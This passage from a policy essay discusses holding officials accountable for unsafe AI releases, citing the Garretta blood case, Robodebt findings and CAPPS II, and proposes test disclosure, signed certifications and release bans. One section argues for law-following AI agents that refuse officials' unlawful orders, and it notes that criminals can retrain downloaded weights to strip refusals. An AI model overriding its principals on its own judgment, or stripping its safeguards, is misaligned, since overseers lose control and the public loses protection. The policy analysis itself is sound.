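Prison is the one sanction that a government cannot bear on an official's behalf. In 1985 Michel Garretta, the director of France's national blood transfusion centre, went on distributing blood products for haemophiliacs that he knew were contaminated with HIV. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 1992. His prosecution is about as close as any comes to the hospital example, because he ran a public body that released a dangerous product. But Garretta knew of the danger, whereas officials who skip a test avoid finding out whether there is one.

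Prosecutions of this kind are rare. The Dutch finance ministry reported its tax office to prosecutors in 2020, but they declined to open a case, partly because Dutch criminal law protects the state when it carries out public tasks. In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission ended its investigation in March 2026 and found that two of the six people referred by the royal commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Commission referred nobody for prosecution because it had obtained key admissions under powers that make them inadmissible in a criminal trial.

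That result shows a tradeoff in which investigators who force people to talk learn more about what went wrong but often lose the ability to punish them for it. A government that mainly wants its next AI project to be safer might reasonably choose the information over the punishment. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that repairing the system will take much more than findings against individuals.

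### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Weil suggests law-following AI as a restraint on governments, but an AI agent is not a legal person and most laws do not apply to it. One solution is to treat the agent as if it had a person's duties. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this to the case of a king who is immune from prosecution but can still be said to have broken the law. An agent could likewise refuse to do what would be illegal for a person, even where no court could punish the official who asked.

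Such an agent might have made Robodebt harder to launch. People removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to ministers, and an agent drafting it might have refused to remove them or left a record of the request. But a government that wants to evade the law can order a more obedient model, or overrule the agent and have people do the work. Law-following training would help the hospital even less, because criminals who download a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse.

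### Before the weights are public

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system ran for years after the first warnings, but their governments could still stop them, cancel debts and return money. A government that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. Damages, fines, inquiries and prosecutions all come after the harm, so they can protect a hospital from an attack that uses the model only if officials foresee these consequences and act differently. Officials who expect to have left their posts before anyone traces an attack to their model have little reason to do so.

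A court order could come in time, but only if someone outside the agency learns of the skipped test. Agencies could be required to publish their test plans and results some weeks before a release, which would give outsiders time to object and sue. Employees who report a missing test would also need protection. The full results for a model with dangerous abilities might help criminals, so some of them would have to go to a security-cleared reviewer instead of being published.

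A law could also require a named official to sign a statement that the agency has run every mandatory test and to attach the results. Signing falsely would be a crime even if no one was hurt, so prosecutors would not have to prove what caused a patient's death. Such a law would have suited the Robodebt case, where missing information was a smaller problem than what officials left out when they passed information on. It would do nothing about an official who honestly certified a weak set of tests.

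The most direct method is to forbid a system's release until an independent body has seen the test results. The United States has tried this. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government planned a program called CAPPS II to score airline passengers for risk. In 2003 Congress barred spending on its deployment until GAO, the congressional audit agency, had reported on eight conditions, including accuracy tests and a way for passengers to appeal. GAO found in February 2004 that the program had met only one, and the government cancelled it that summer. Congress put similar conditions on the successor program, Secure Flight, which did not start until 2009.

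When President George W. Bush signed the 2003 law, he objected that Congress could not give its own auditors a veto over the executive and said he would treat the condition as advisory, but the program stopped anyway. Congress could attach the same kind of condition to the Department of Energy's budget for Genesis-Science-1. Because publishing a file costs almost nothing, though, Congress would also need to explicitly ban release.
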